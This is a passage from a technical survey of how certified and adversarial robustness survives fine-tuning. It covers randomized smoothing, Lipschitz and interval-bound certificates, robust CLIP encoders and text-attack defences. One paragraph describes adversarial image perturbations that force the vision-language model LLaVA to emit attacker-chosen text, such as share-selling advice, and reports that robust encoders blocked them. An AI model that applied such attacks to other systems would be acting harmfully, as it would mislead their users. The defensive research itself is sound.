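
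### Certifying a prediction by majority vote

Randomized smoothing starts with an ordinary classifier $f$ and builds a second classifier $g$ from it. To classify an image, $g$ makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\left[f(x+\delta)=c\right],\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

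Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the second most common. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the image can alter $g$'s answer if its ℓ2 length is below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. With only two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the radius simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

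*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains the formula with a bound on the vote: whatever $f$ is, $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's vote share can change by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance the attacker moves the image. Suppose σ is 0.25 and $f$ picks "cat" over "dog" on 99% of the noisy copies. $\Phi^{-1}$ of the "cat" share is then 2.33. It has to fall to 0 for a tie and can fall by at most 4 per unit of distance, so the attacker has to move the image by at least $2.33/4 = 0.58$.

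These distances assume pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change of length 0.58 spread evenly across them alters each by about 2.7 steps out of 255. The 8/255 attacks in earlier experiments can make changes of length up to 1.74, three times this radius.

The exact vote shares of a large network can't be computed, so the certification program estimates them. It classifies about 100 noisy copies of the input to find the leading class, then typically 100,000 new ones to count that class's votes. It uses the count to calculate a lower bound on $p_A$, with a 0.1% risk that the true share is lower. It assumes all the other votes could go to a single rival class, and abstains if the lower bound is not above one half.

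If the model classifies 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies as "cat", the lower bound is about 0.989 and the certified radius is 0.57, slightly less than the exact 0.58. If it classifies 990 of 1,000 as "cat", the radius is only about 0.49, because a smaller sample leaves more uncertainty. Even if it classifies all 100,000 copies as "cat", the certified radius is no more than about 0.95 at this noise level, so larger radii need more noise.

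### What can transfer and what cannot

The radius formula holds for any classifier, so it still applies after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can change the votes that go into it. If the fine-tuned network picks "cat" on only 70% of the noisy copies, the radius falls from 0.58 to 0.13, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.70)$ is only 0.52. A change of length 0.3 is within the old radius but outside the new one, so it might now alter the prediction.

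Each certificate therefore applies only to one set of weights and one image. After fine-tuning, the developer has to run the vote again for every image that needs a certificate. If the new task has different classes, the old certificate may even be for a class that the new model can't predict.

What can transfer is the ability to earn certificates, which depends on how well $f$ classifies noisy images. This is a less demanding property than resistance to attacks, since $f$ has to be right only on most random noise, not on the worst possible change. It is closer to resistance to image corruption, some of which survived full fine-tuning in Yamada and Otani's experiments. (Adding noise to the weights instead of the image gives a different guarantee, about changes to the model.)

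### Pretraining on clean and noisy images together

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*, measured how much of this ability survives fine-tuning. They pretrained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, gave it a new head and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. In the table, "noisy" means noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. For "clean and noisy" pretraining, they chose each image's noise level at random from a set that included zero. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25.

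| Pretraining images | Fine-tuning images | Fine-tuning all the weights | Training only the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 97.8% / 10.1% | 94.3% / 10.1% |
| Clean | Noisy | 77.6% / 69.4% | 23.8% / 16.5% |
| Noisy | Clean | 94.4% / 21.6% | 84.8% / 65.9% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 83.1% / 72.6% | 77.9% / 72.6% |
| Clean and noisy | Clean, one epoch | 96.6% / 65.9% | 94.7% / 65.3% |
| Clean and noisy | Clean | 98.0% / 71.4% | 96.0% / 67.3% |

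CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so 10.1% is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. The backbone pretrained only on noisy images showed the same pattern as in the experiments with attacks. Certified accuracy was 65.9% when the backbone was frozen and only a head was trained on clean images, but 21.6% after fine-tuning all the weights on clean images.

Pretraining on both clean and noisy images almost eliminated this loss. After full fine-tuning on clean images, certified accuracy was 71.4%, higher than with the frozen backbone and close to the 72.6% from using noisy images in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data included no noisy images from the new task, so the model's ability to classify them must have come from pretraining.

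The two figures in each cell belong to different classifiers. Clean accuracy is that of the base network $f$ on a single unaltered image, while the certificates cover the smoothed classifier $g$. For the best model fine-tuned on clean images, $f$ was right on 98.0% of the images and $g$ on 85.5%. Qiu and colleagues' claim that their method does not compromise clean accuracy is therefore true only of $f$. A developer who wants the guarantee has to accept the lower accuracy of $g$.

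The same model's certified accuracy also fell quickly as the radius grew, to 49.0% at 0.5 and 17.7% at 1.0. When fine-tuning also used both clean and noisy images, certified accuracy was 77.6%, 57.5% and 23.8% at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, so noise still helped at that stage. The paper's headline figure of 80.1% at 0.25 comes from a separate comparison with other methods, not from the clean fine-tuning in the table.

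The approach also worked on CIFAR-100, a harder task. After one epoch of clean fine-tuning, certified accuracy at 0.25 was 41.9%, compared with 33.6% for a network trained from scratch on noisy CIFAR-100 images. The base network's clean accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 29.5% for the one trained from scratch.

Differences of a few points are weak evidence, though, because the paper reports 72.6% certified accuracy in one table and 78.6% in another for what appears to be the same configuration, with a noise level of 0.25 at both stages. That variation is far too small to explain the gap between 21.6% and 71.4%.

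### The distribution gap

Qiu and colleagues explain the results by how much the fine-tuning images differ from the pretraining images. A backbone pretrained only on noisy images has to change a lot to fit clean ones, and it loses its ability to handle noise as it does. If pretraining already included clean images, fine-tuning on them needs only small changes, which leave the rest of the network's behaviour intact.

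This explanation fits the table, where freezing the noise-only backbone prevented the loss, so the damage came from changes to its weights. It also explains why the mixed backbone reached 96.6% clean accuracy after a single epoch, since it had little left to learn about clean images. Measuring whether the mixed backbone's weights or features changed less during fine-tuning would test the explanation more directly. The learning rate may also have contributed, because the team tried three rates for each model and kept the best result. The noise-only backbone may have needed a higher rate to fit clean images well, which would itself have caused more forgetting.

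If the account is right, mixing clean images into adversarial pretraining might reduce the loss of robustness in the same way. Most of the robust backbones in earlier experiments learned only from attacked images, so clean fine-tuning took them to data they had not trained on. Mixing might help less here, though, because a model has to resist the worst change an attacker can find, and small changes in the weights could make it vulnerable to new attacks.

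### The damage from batch normalisation

The type of normalisation layer mattered as much as the pretraining images. Most ResNets use batch normalisation, which computes the mean and variance across the batch. Qiu and colleagues replaced it with three alternatives that compute them separately for each image, then repeated the mixed pretraining and clean fine-tuning.

| Normalisation | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.25 |
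|---|---|---|
| Batch | 98.3% | 12.3% |
| Instance | 97.6% | 66.3% |
| Group | 98.3% | 71.4% |
| Layer | 98.0% | 71.4% |

With batch normalisation, certified accuracy was barely above chance, even though clean accuracy looked normal. The batch statistics are computed from a mixture of clean and noisy images during pretraining, but only from clean images during fine-tuning. The same clean image therefore produces different normalised features at the two stages, and the network has to adjust its weights to compensate. Normalising each image by its own statistics avoids this change.

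Batch normalisation may be a second source of damage at test time, when it uses averages stored during training. After clean fine-tuning, these averages come only from clean images, but the vote uses only noisy images, so the network would normalise them with the wrong statistics.

The problem has also come up in adversarial training, where Shafahi and colleagues froze their batch-normalisation layers during fine-tuning and TWINS keeps a copy of the pretraining statistics. Replacing batch normalisation wasn't enough in Qiu and colleagues' own experiments, although they write that it alone can let robustness transfer without freezing the features. Their noise-only backbone used layer normalisation and still fell to 21.6% after full fine-tuning, so the mixed pretraining was necessary too. Their result doesn't refute Shafahi and colleagues' advice to freeze the features, because that advice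 concerned networks that had to resist attacks rather than random noise.

### Adding a denoiser and fine-tuning on its output

Few public backbones were pretrained on noisy images. Denoised smoothing is one way to certify them anyway, by placing a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The program adds noise to each copy of the image, the denoiser removes as much noise as it can, and the classifier labels the result, with each label counting as one vote. The radius formula still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as $f$.

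The denoiser is usually a diffusion model, and at high noise levels it may turn an image of one class into a convincing image of another. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, call these images hallucinated. Fine-tuning on them teaches the classifier to label what now looks like a dog as a cat. Their method, FT-CADIS, uses the classifier itself to filter them out:

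1. Make several noisy copies of a training image and denoise them.
2. Keep the copies that the classifier assigns to the correct class. If there are none, keep the one with the highest score for that class.
3. Train the classifier on the copies that remain.
4. If every copy passed the filter, also search near each one for a small change that moves the classifier's prediction as far as possible from its average over all the copies, and train on the worst case.

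The program repeats the filtering at every update because the classifier gets better at recognising denoised images. The last step is a form of adversarial training. Without the condition on this step, accuracy at a noise level of 1.00 on CIFAR-10 fell to about chance.

The fairest comparison is on CIFAR-10, where an earlier method used the same classifier and denoiser as FT-CADIS but fine-tuned on all the denoised images. FT-CADIS raised certified accuracy from 79.3% to 80.3% at a radius of 0.25, from 48.7% to 54.5% at 0.75, and from 35.5% to 39.9% at 1.00. The gain at 1.00 came with lower accuracy at a radius of zero, 74.9% compared with 81.5% for the earlier method. For each radius, the team reports the best of three models trained at different noise levels, so the scores for different radii may come from different models.

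On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues used LoRA to train 0.9 million weights, about 1% of the classifier. Certified accuracy was 60.1% at a radius of 1 and 39.4% at a radius of 2, compared with 54.3% and 29.5% for the best earlier method with a denoiser. The earlier method's classifier was more than three times as large, but it was pretrained differently and wasn't fine-tuned on denoised images, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

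Both classifiers had already learned their task before FT-CADIS began, so the experiments show that a short round of fine-tuning can make a trained model certifiable. They do not show that certifiability survives a later change of task. Certification is also slow, because the denoiser, which has 552 million weights on ImageNet, must process every noisy copy before the classifier classifies it.

### Training a few weights on noisy images

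In *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, Fu and Wang (2024) use LoRA, adapters or trainable prompts to train an ordinary vision transformer to classify images with added noise, without a denoiser. LoRA trained only 81,000 of the model's 86.6 million weights, but it did better on CIFAR-10 than full fine-tuning with the same noisy images.

Their most relevant experiment also changed the task. One round of parameter-efficient fine-tuning on noisy images from the new dataset gave certified accuracy comparable to adapting the model first and training it on noise afterwards. A developer who already plans to use LoRA could therefore make the model certifiable in the same run. The backbone had no special training on noise, so the model acquired its certifiability during fine-tuning.

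Fu and Wang's main numerical claim is that PEFTSmoothing certifies over 98% of CIFAR-10 images, more than 20 points above denoised smoothing. But the two figures do not seem to measure the same thing. The paper's figures for other methods match those that Jang and colleagues give for radii of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. Its figures for PEFTSmoothing are listed under the same four numbers, but there the numbers are noise levels, and the figures seem to give accuracy at a radius of zero. A model can classify nearly every noisy image correctly and still have few images certified at a radius of 1.

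The figures are surprisingly high, even for accuracies at a radius of zero. At a noise level of 1.00, LoRA reached 94.6%, while FT-CADIS reached at most 74.9%. One possible reason is that this kind of vision transformer normally needs CIFAR-10 images enlarged to seven times their width. If the program adds noise after enlarging the image, each original pixel has 49 noisy copies, and averaging them cuts the noise to a seventh. Enlarging the image would also multiply the L2 norm of any change to it by seven, so the radii would not be comparable with those of other methods.

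On ImageNet, the LoRA model had 61.08% certified accuracy at a noise level of 0.50 but only 3.9% accuracy on images without noise. If both figures are right, the fine-tuned network can handle little besides noisy images, so its operator could not turn off the noise to get faster answers.

Fu and Wang also tested a version for models that a developer can query but not modify. A small network learns to add a helpful pattern to each image, using the model's outputs to estimate which patterns work. On CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 0.25, this version reached 83% certified accuracy (again apparently at a radius of zero), compared with about 60% for an older denoiser.

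### Copying a certifiable model

A developer who already has one certifiable model can use it to train others. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2022) introduces Certified Robustness Transfer, which trains a new student network to match an existing teacher's predicted probabilities on noisy images. If the student gives the correct class about the same probability as the teacher does on those images, that class will win about the same share of the vote, and the student's certificates will be similar to the teacher's.

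Shao and colleagues found that matching a robust teacher's outputs on clean images transferred little robustness to the student. Here the student learns to match the teacher on the same kind of images later used in the vote, which closes most of the gap between training and certification.

The teacher was a ResNet trained with the established but slow SmoothMix method, and it certified 68.25% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25. Three students with newer architectures reached 68.91% to 69.57%, slightly more than the same architectures trained directly with SmoothMix, and they trained about eight times faster on average. But the teacher and students used the same dataset and classes. The method transfers certifiability to a new architecture, so a developer with a new task would first need a certifiable teacher for that task.

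### Deterministic certificates

Smoothing always leaves a small risk of error from sampling, and each certificate takes thousands of passes through the network. Deterministic methods avoid both problems by calculating a limit on how much any allowed change to the input can shift the outputs.

Interval bound propagation can certify a prediction for a box of possible inputs. As *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes, if the inputs lie within ε of a centre $x_0$, the outputs of a linear layer with weights $W$ lie within $|W|\varepsilon$ of $Wx_0$, where $|W|$ holds the weights' absolute values. Repeating this through every layer gives a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each rival. If all these bounds are positive, the prediction is certified. The true lead may never fall as low as its bound, because the bounds usually become looser from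 layer to layer.

Clean fine-tuning does not penalize wide interval bounds. Take a unit with weights 2 and −3 and two inputs that are both 1. Its output is −1, and if each input can change by up to 0.1, the output can change by up to 0.5. If fine-tuning changes the weights to 2.5 and −3.5, the output is still −1, so the loss on this input stays the same. But the output can now change by up to 0.6, and later layers may widen the interval further.

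The other main approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. For ℓ2 changes, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

$$\frac{f(x)_y-\max_{j\ne y} f(x)_j}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

which takes one pass through the network. Networks with $L=1$ are the most common design. If the correct class leads by 0.8, the radius is 0.57.

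Brau and colleagues group these networks by how training limits their Lipschitz constant, and this grouping suggests how fine-tuning would affect the limit. In the first group, layers compute their weights from free parameters by a formula that always gives a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so ordinary fine-tuning of those parameters preserves the limit. The second group depends on a special optimiser that keeps each weight matrix orthogonal, meaning that the matrix preserves lengths. Fine-tuning such a network with a standard optimiser would break the limit at the first step. The third group uses a penalty in the training loss, which enforces the limit only approximately, and nothing enforces it if the developer fine-tunes without the penalty.

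Certified radii can also shrink even when fine-tuning preserves the Lipschitz bound. If clean fine-tuning leaves a network with $L=1$ but reduces the correct class's margin from 0.8 to 0.1, the certified radius falls from 0.57 to 0.07. Brau and colleagues warn that a network trained without attention to the margin may give certified radii that are correct but close to zero.

### Measurements after a change of task

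Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, fine-tuned a network of the first kind. They trained it on ImageNet to imitate the features of an existing model of image similarity, then fine-tuned it on NIGHT, a dataset of human judgements about which of two pictures looks more like a reference picture. The layers kept the Lipschitz constant at 1 throughout. If $M$ is the difference between the two pictures' distances from the reference and $g_\theta$ is the network with its output scaled to length 1, the certified radius for changes to the reference is

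$$\frac{M}{\|g_\theta(x_0)-g_\theta(x_1)\|_2},$$

where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the two pictures.

Ghazanfari and colleagues report good certified accuracy on NIGHT, which shows that a network can still be certified deterministically after fine-tuning has changed every layer. However, the fine-tuning loss deliberately widened the margins, so the result reflects both pretraining and fine-tuning. The task also involves choosing between only two pictures, which is easier to certify than a choice among many classes.

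*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) provides evidence on ordinary classification with a frozen backbone. In its setting, a company keeps its encoder on a server, and customers train their own classifiers on the encoder's features. The customer calculates how far an image's features could move without changing the prediction. The server converts this distance into a certified radius for the image by binary search, using an upper bound on how far an input change of each size can move the features. Nern and colleagues' attack on the features could not provide such a bound.

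The choice of pretraining made a large difference. With encoders pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet and classifiers trained on house numbers, the average certified radius was 0.011 for ordinary contrastive pretraining and 0.014 for RoCL, which uses adversarial training. It was 0.275 when pretraining included a penalty on the weights that keeps the upper bound small. These figures come from smoothing the customer's classifier, a method with a small risk of error, but Qu and colleagues also found larger radii with deterministic certification. An adversarially trained encoder may resist attacks quite well and still receive almost no certificates, because a bound calculated from its weights can be much larger than the true shift.

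Downstream developers could also limit how much the layers they fine-tune can amplify an attack. *CARTL* does this by dividing the weights of each fine-tuned layer by their spectral norm, the most that the layer can stretch any input, and multiplying them by a chosen constant. A certificate would also need a known limit for the frozen layers below and an accurate value for the norm. Brau and colleagues note that the usual way of computing the norm, repeated multiplication, approaches the true value from below. If the result is 1.0 when the true norm is 1.25, the reported radius is 25% too large.

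### The missing experiment

There seems to be little evidence beyond these cases. Searches of recent preprints found no study that measured interval-bound certified accuracy after a change of task. The searches were for interval-bound training followed by fine-tuning on a new dataset, and for Lipschitz-constrained networks after fine-tuning.

Until recently, deterministic methods may have been too weak on large datasets for the question to matter much. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled LipNeXt, a Lipschitz-constrained network, to two billion weights and certified 41.2% of ImageNet images at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), with 57.0% clean accuracy. A second model, trained for larger changes, certified 22.4% at a radius of 1, far below FT-CADIS's 60.1%. Even so, networks this large are expensive, so developers would want to reuse them. LipNeXt depends on a special optimiser, which anyone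 fine-tuning all its weights would also need.

Another obstacle is that most public backbones are vision transformers, and standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. *CertViT* (2023) tries to adapt pretrained transformers by reducing the Lipschitz constants of individual layers while keeping each layer's outputs close to the originals. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

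Developers who need deterministic, single-pass certificates on a new task can't yet tell from published results whether to start from a certified backbone. A useful experiment would fine-tune two copies of one certified backbone on a new dataset, one with ordinary cross-entropy and the other with a loss that rewards wide margins, and compare their certified accuracy with that of the same architecture trained from scratch. If the copy trained with cross-entropy kept most of the certified accuracy, developers could produce these certificates on new tasks without any special training of their own.

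## Vision-language models and language models

The image classifiers in earlier experiments needed a new head for every new set of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, can do without one. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and its training gave matching images and texts similar features. To classify a photograph, a program writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and chooses the class whose text features point in the direction closest to the image's features. If $g_\theta$ is the image encoder, $h$ the text encoder and $t_k$ the text for class $k$, the score for that class is

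$$f_k(x)=\cos(g_\theta(x),h(t_k)).$$

In zero-shot classification, the text features serve as the rows of a linear head and need no training for the new task. Because no weights change, a zero-shot test resembles the earlier tests of frozen backbones. It can show that robustness extends to new images and classes, but not how much would remain after fine-tuning.

### Two ways to make CLIP robust

Ordinary CLIP has almost no adversarial robustness for fine-tuning to preserve. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks at 2/255 reduced a large CLIP model's average accuracy on 13 datasets from 73.1% to 0.0%. Training CLIP adversarially from scratch would take enormous computing power, so researchers usually fine-tune only the image encoder adversarially.

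One method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), uses labelled ImageNet photographs and a text for each of the 1,000 classes:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x+\delta)}}\right].$$

This is ordinary adversarial training with a fixed head defined by the class texts. Schlarmann's team points out two drawbacks. The loss depends only on how images compare with those 1,000 texts, so training may distort features that other classes need. The cosine also ignores the length of the feature vector, so training could triple every feature without changing the loss. A larger model that takes the features as input would then receive values unlike those it was trained on.

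Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses no labels or texts. If $g_{\theta_0}$ is the original image encoder, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|g_\theta(x+\delta)-g_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2^2\right].$$

FARE trains the encoder to keep an attacked image's features close to the features that the original encoder gave the clean image. The allowed attacks include leaving the image unchanged, so the objective also keeps clean features close to their original values. If an image's features under any allowed attack are at most $r$ from its original clean features, then no allowed change can move its features by more than $2r$ from their new clean values. The feature penalty of Shafahi and colleagues compared the two backbones on clean images only and relied on the original being robust. FARE can start from a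 fragile encoder because it uses only that encoder's clean features.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that keeping the features close also preserves zero-shot classification. For any text $t$, the cosine changes by at most

$$\frac{2}{\|g_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2}\,\|g_\theta(x)-g_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2 .$$

If the original feature vector has length 10 and the new one is 0.5 away, no class score can change by more than 0.1, so a class that led by over 0.2 stays ahead. The inequality holds for any two vectors, so it also applies to attacked images. But it doesn't certify robustness, because PGD only estimates the largest distance an attack can produce.

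Both methods ran for two epochs on ImageNet, which took about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then under attack at 2/255 and 4/255, using two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

| Image encoder | ImageNet | Average of 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 73.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% / 62.3% / 37.3% | 60.0% / 43.6% / 27.0% |
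| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% / 46.1% / 16.6% | 67.0% / 43.1% / 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% / 60.6% / 44.3% | 54.2% / 42.3% / 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% / 52.4% / 33.3% | 61.1% / 45.9% / 32.4% |

TeCoA was more robust on ImageNet, whose labels it had used in training. On the other datasets, FARE kept about seven points more clean accuracy. Its half-point lead in average robust accuracy at 4/255 comes from one dataset, PCAM, which has two classes of tissue image. FARE scored 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% under attack, about what a model would score by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, average robust accuracy is 30.9% for TeCoA and 31.0% for FARE.

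### Zero-shot robustness in 2026

Recent methods change the images and texts used in adversarial fine-tuning. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* that labelled photographs are a poor substitute for the varied web data that CLIP first learned from. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses a million captioned images collected from the web. It attacks the images in each batch so that they no longer match their captions, then trains the image encoder to restore the matches. A fuller version adds separate penalties for large shifts in the features and in the predictions.

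The experiments used a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, and adversarial perturbations of only 1/255 in training. The table gives accuracy averaged over 14 datasets, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. PMG-AFT is TeCoA with an added penalty for departing from the original model's predictions.

| Method | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% | 16.57% | 2.49% |
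| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 33.89% | 17.00% | 2.26% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 34.94% | 19.01% | 4.15% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.84% | 37.74% | 20.35% | 3.98% |

The penalty on features raised clean accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. The penalty on predictions raised robust accuracy from 34.94% to 37.40% and slightly lowered clean accuracy. FARE had the highest clean accuracy of the methods tested (59.45%) but only 20.97% robust accuracy at 1/255, so it stays closer to the original model but is less robust. None of these small models kept much accuracy at 4/255, four times the perturbation size used in their training.

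In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that an attack that weakens an image's match with a simple text, such as "a photo of a platypus", may not weaken its match with a fuller description. The attacks weakened the match with the simple text for every image in their sample, but weakened the match with descriptions written by a language model for only 64.8% of the images. Their fine-tuning method, SAFT, therefore attacks the average match between an image and several descriptions of its class, after discarding the descriptions least related to the class name.

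In the SAFT experiments, models were trained on Tiny-ImageNet and tested on 15 other datasets with perturbations of up to 1/255. Against a 100-step PGD attack, SAFT's accuracy averaged 35.35%, compared with 31.50% for TGA-ZSR, whose loss it builds on. The lead was smaller under AutoAttack, at 30.06% against 28.89%.

Those AutoAttack figures warrant caution. When Xing's team trained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet, it scored 37.93% under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack. A collapse like that usually indicates gradient masking. Zhang's team saw no collapse, perhaps because they used different training data. But in their results on Tiny-ImageNet, TGA-ZSR scored slightly higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, which is odd because AutoAttack is the stronger attack. SAFT uses TGA-ZSR's loss by default, so another team should test SAFT with AutoAttack before anyone relies on its scores.

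*Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (Fu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) removes the need for a robust teacher. Fu, Huang and Zhang observed that an ordinary CLIP model keeps most of its accuracy on adversarial images computed against a CLIP model with a different architecture, and they use the first model's predictions on those images to train the second. The teacher is robust only in a limited sense, since an attacker with its weights could still fool it.

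### A robust encoder inside a larger model

Many models that answer questions about pictures use CLIP to encode the images. LLaVA, for example, passes the features from a CLIP image encoder through a small connecting network to the language model Vicuna. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with a robust one without retraining the rest of the model. They then attacked the whole system by computing image changes that would degrade its captions or answers.

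The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion weights on clean images, then at 2/255 and 4/255. CIDEr scores a caption by its similarity to captions that people wrote for the same image, and can exceed 100.

| Image encoder | Captions on COCO (CIDEr) | Questions on VQAv2 (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 / 4.0 / 3.1 | 74.5% / 2.9% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 / 50.9 / 35.3 | 63.2% / 41.0% / 31.7% |
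| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 / 53.6 / 31.0 | 71.7% / 34.9% / 23.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 / 57.1 / 40.9 | 68.3% / 40.7% / 30.5% |

A good deal of robustness carried over to tasks the encoder had never trained on. Clean performance fell less with FARE than with TeCoA, as expected, since FARE keeps the encoder's features close to those LLaVA was trained with. Under attack at 4/255, captions kept about 40% of their clean score with either method. The robust encoders also made LLaVA worse at telling whether a named object was in a picture. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed objects and false reports, fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA.

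The team also tried to make LLaVA produce an exact text of the attacker's choice, such as advice to sell one's shares. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts at 2/255. With the encoders trained at 4/255, it never succeeded, even with a budget of 4/255 and 10,000 steps. Forcing an exact text is much harder than spoiling a caption, so this result is compatible with the large drops in the table. With only 500 steps, the attack succeeded much less often even against the original encoder.

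Models that share an encoder also share its weaknesses. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both build on CLIP but use different language models, and adversarial images made to attack OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's caption score to 25.5. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same images.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues added captions to FARE's objective in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (July 2026). Their method, DAFT, keeps the FARE loss and also requires an attacked image to match its own caption better than the most similar wrong caption in the batch, by a margin of 0.2 in cosine similarity. They trained every method on COCO at 4/255 and put the resulting encoders into LLaVA.

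At a test budget of 4/255, DAFT had an average caption score of 32.7, compared with 30.6 for FARE, and an average accuracy on questions of 24.5%, compared with 23.6%. It did slightly worse than FARE on clean images. Training data seems to matter more than the added captions. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, FARE scored 26.7% when Wang's team trained it on COCO and 34.6% when Schlarmann's team trained it on ImageNet, which is about ten times as large.

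### Changing the weights afterwards

Neither team changed any weights after installing the robust encoder, so the results show that robustness survives being moved into a larger system but don't cover further tuning. The effect of further tuning probably depends on which part of the system changes.

If a developer tunes the connecting network and the language model but leaves the encoder frozen, the possible shift in the features stays the same, as with a new head on a frozen backbone. The rest of the system, however, may react to that shift more or less strongly than before. For instance, if the connecting network's weights doubled, the language model would receive twice the shift. Retraining could also improve clean performance, and Schlarmann and colleagues note that it would correct TeCoA's problem with feature length.

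The earlier results for robust image classifiers suggest that tuning the encoder itself on clean images is riskier, because FARE's objective no longer limits the shift. For models whose training updates the encoder, Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after all other training, with the tuned encoder's own clean features as the target. This makes sense, but whoever tunes the model last then has to do the adversarial training.

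Similar reasoning applies to adapting a robust CLIP encoder to one dataset. A linear head on the frozen encoder should inherit some robustness, because FARE directly limits the shift in the encoder's output that Nern and colleagues' theorems depend on. Full fine-tuning on clean images would probably remove much of that robustness at perturbation budgets such as 4/255.

The comparisons above don't test whether robustness survives fine-tuning. Zhang's team fine-tuned CLIP on clean Tiny-ImageNet images and measured 79.04% clean accuracy and 13.55% robust accuracy at 1/255, but they started from the ordinary model, which had little robustness to lose. A proper test would be to fine-tune a FARE encoder and an ordinary one on the same clean dataset and attack both at the same budget.

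There is better evidence that adversarial training on one dataset produces robustness partly specific to it. Xing's team trained PMG-AFT on ImageNet, where it had 39.42% robust accuracy at 1/255, compared with 31.15% for AdvFLYP. But AdvFLYP was ahead by 0.3 to 1.5 points on four test sets of images closely related to ImageNet's, which included drawings, difficult photographs and unusual views of everyday objects.

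### Keeping what a language model has learned

Attacks on text often replace words with near-synonyms from a fixed list, because text has no pixel values to change slightly. The budget is then the set of texts that the attacker can reach. In the experiments in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a typical film review had about $6^{108}$ allowed versions, far too many to check. A typical sentence in SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, had about 1,800.

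Dong and colleagues started with BERT and RoBERTa, which were pretrained on large collections of text without adversarial training. They argue that what the models learned in pretraining is still useful for robustness, and that adversarial fine-tuning destroys more of it than ordinary fine-tuning does. They found that the model's weights kept moving away from their pretrained values throughout adversarial fine-tuning, and ended up farther away when the loss put more emphasis on robustness.

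Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT) uses the pretrained model as a reference throughout training, as well as for the starting weights. Let $S$ be the new model's features for a text, $T$ the pretrained model's features, and $Y$ the correct label. RIFT tries to maximise the mutual information between $S$ and the pair $(Y,T)$, which measures how much knowing $S$ reduces uncertainty about the other two. This splits into two parts:

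$$I(S;Y,T)=I(S;Y)+I(S;T\mid Y).$$

The first part rewards features that predict the label, and the second rewards features that preserve the information the pretrained model encoded about the text beyond its label.

Neither part is easy to compute, so RIFT uses losses that approximate them. For the label, it uses a loss of the same form as TRADES. For the pretrained information, it takes $N$ texts with the same label and minimises

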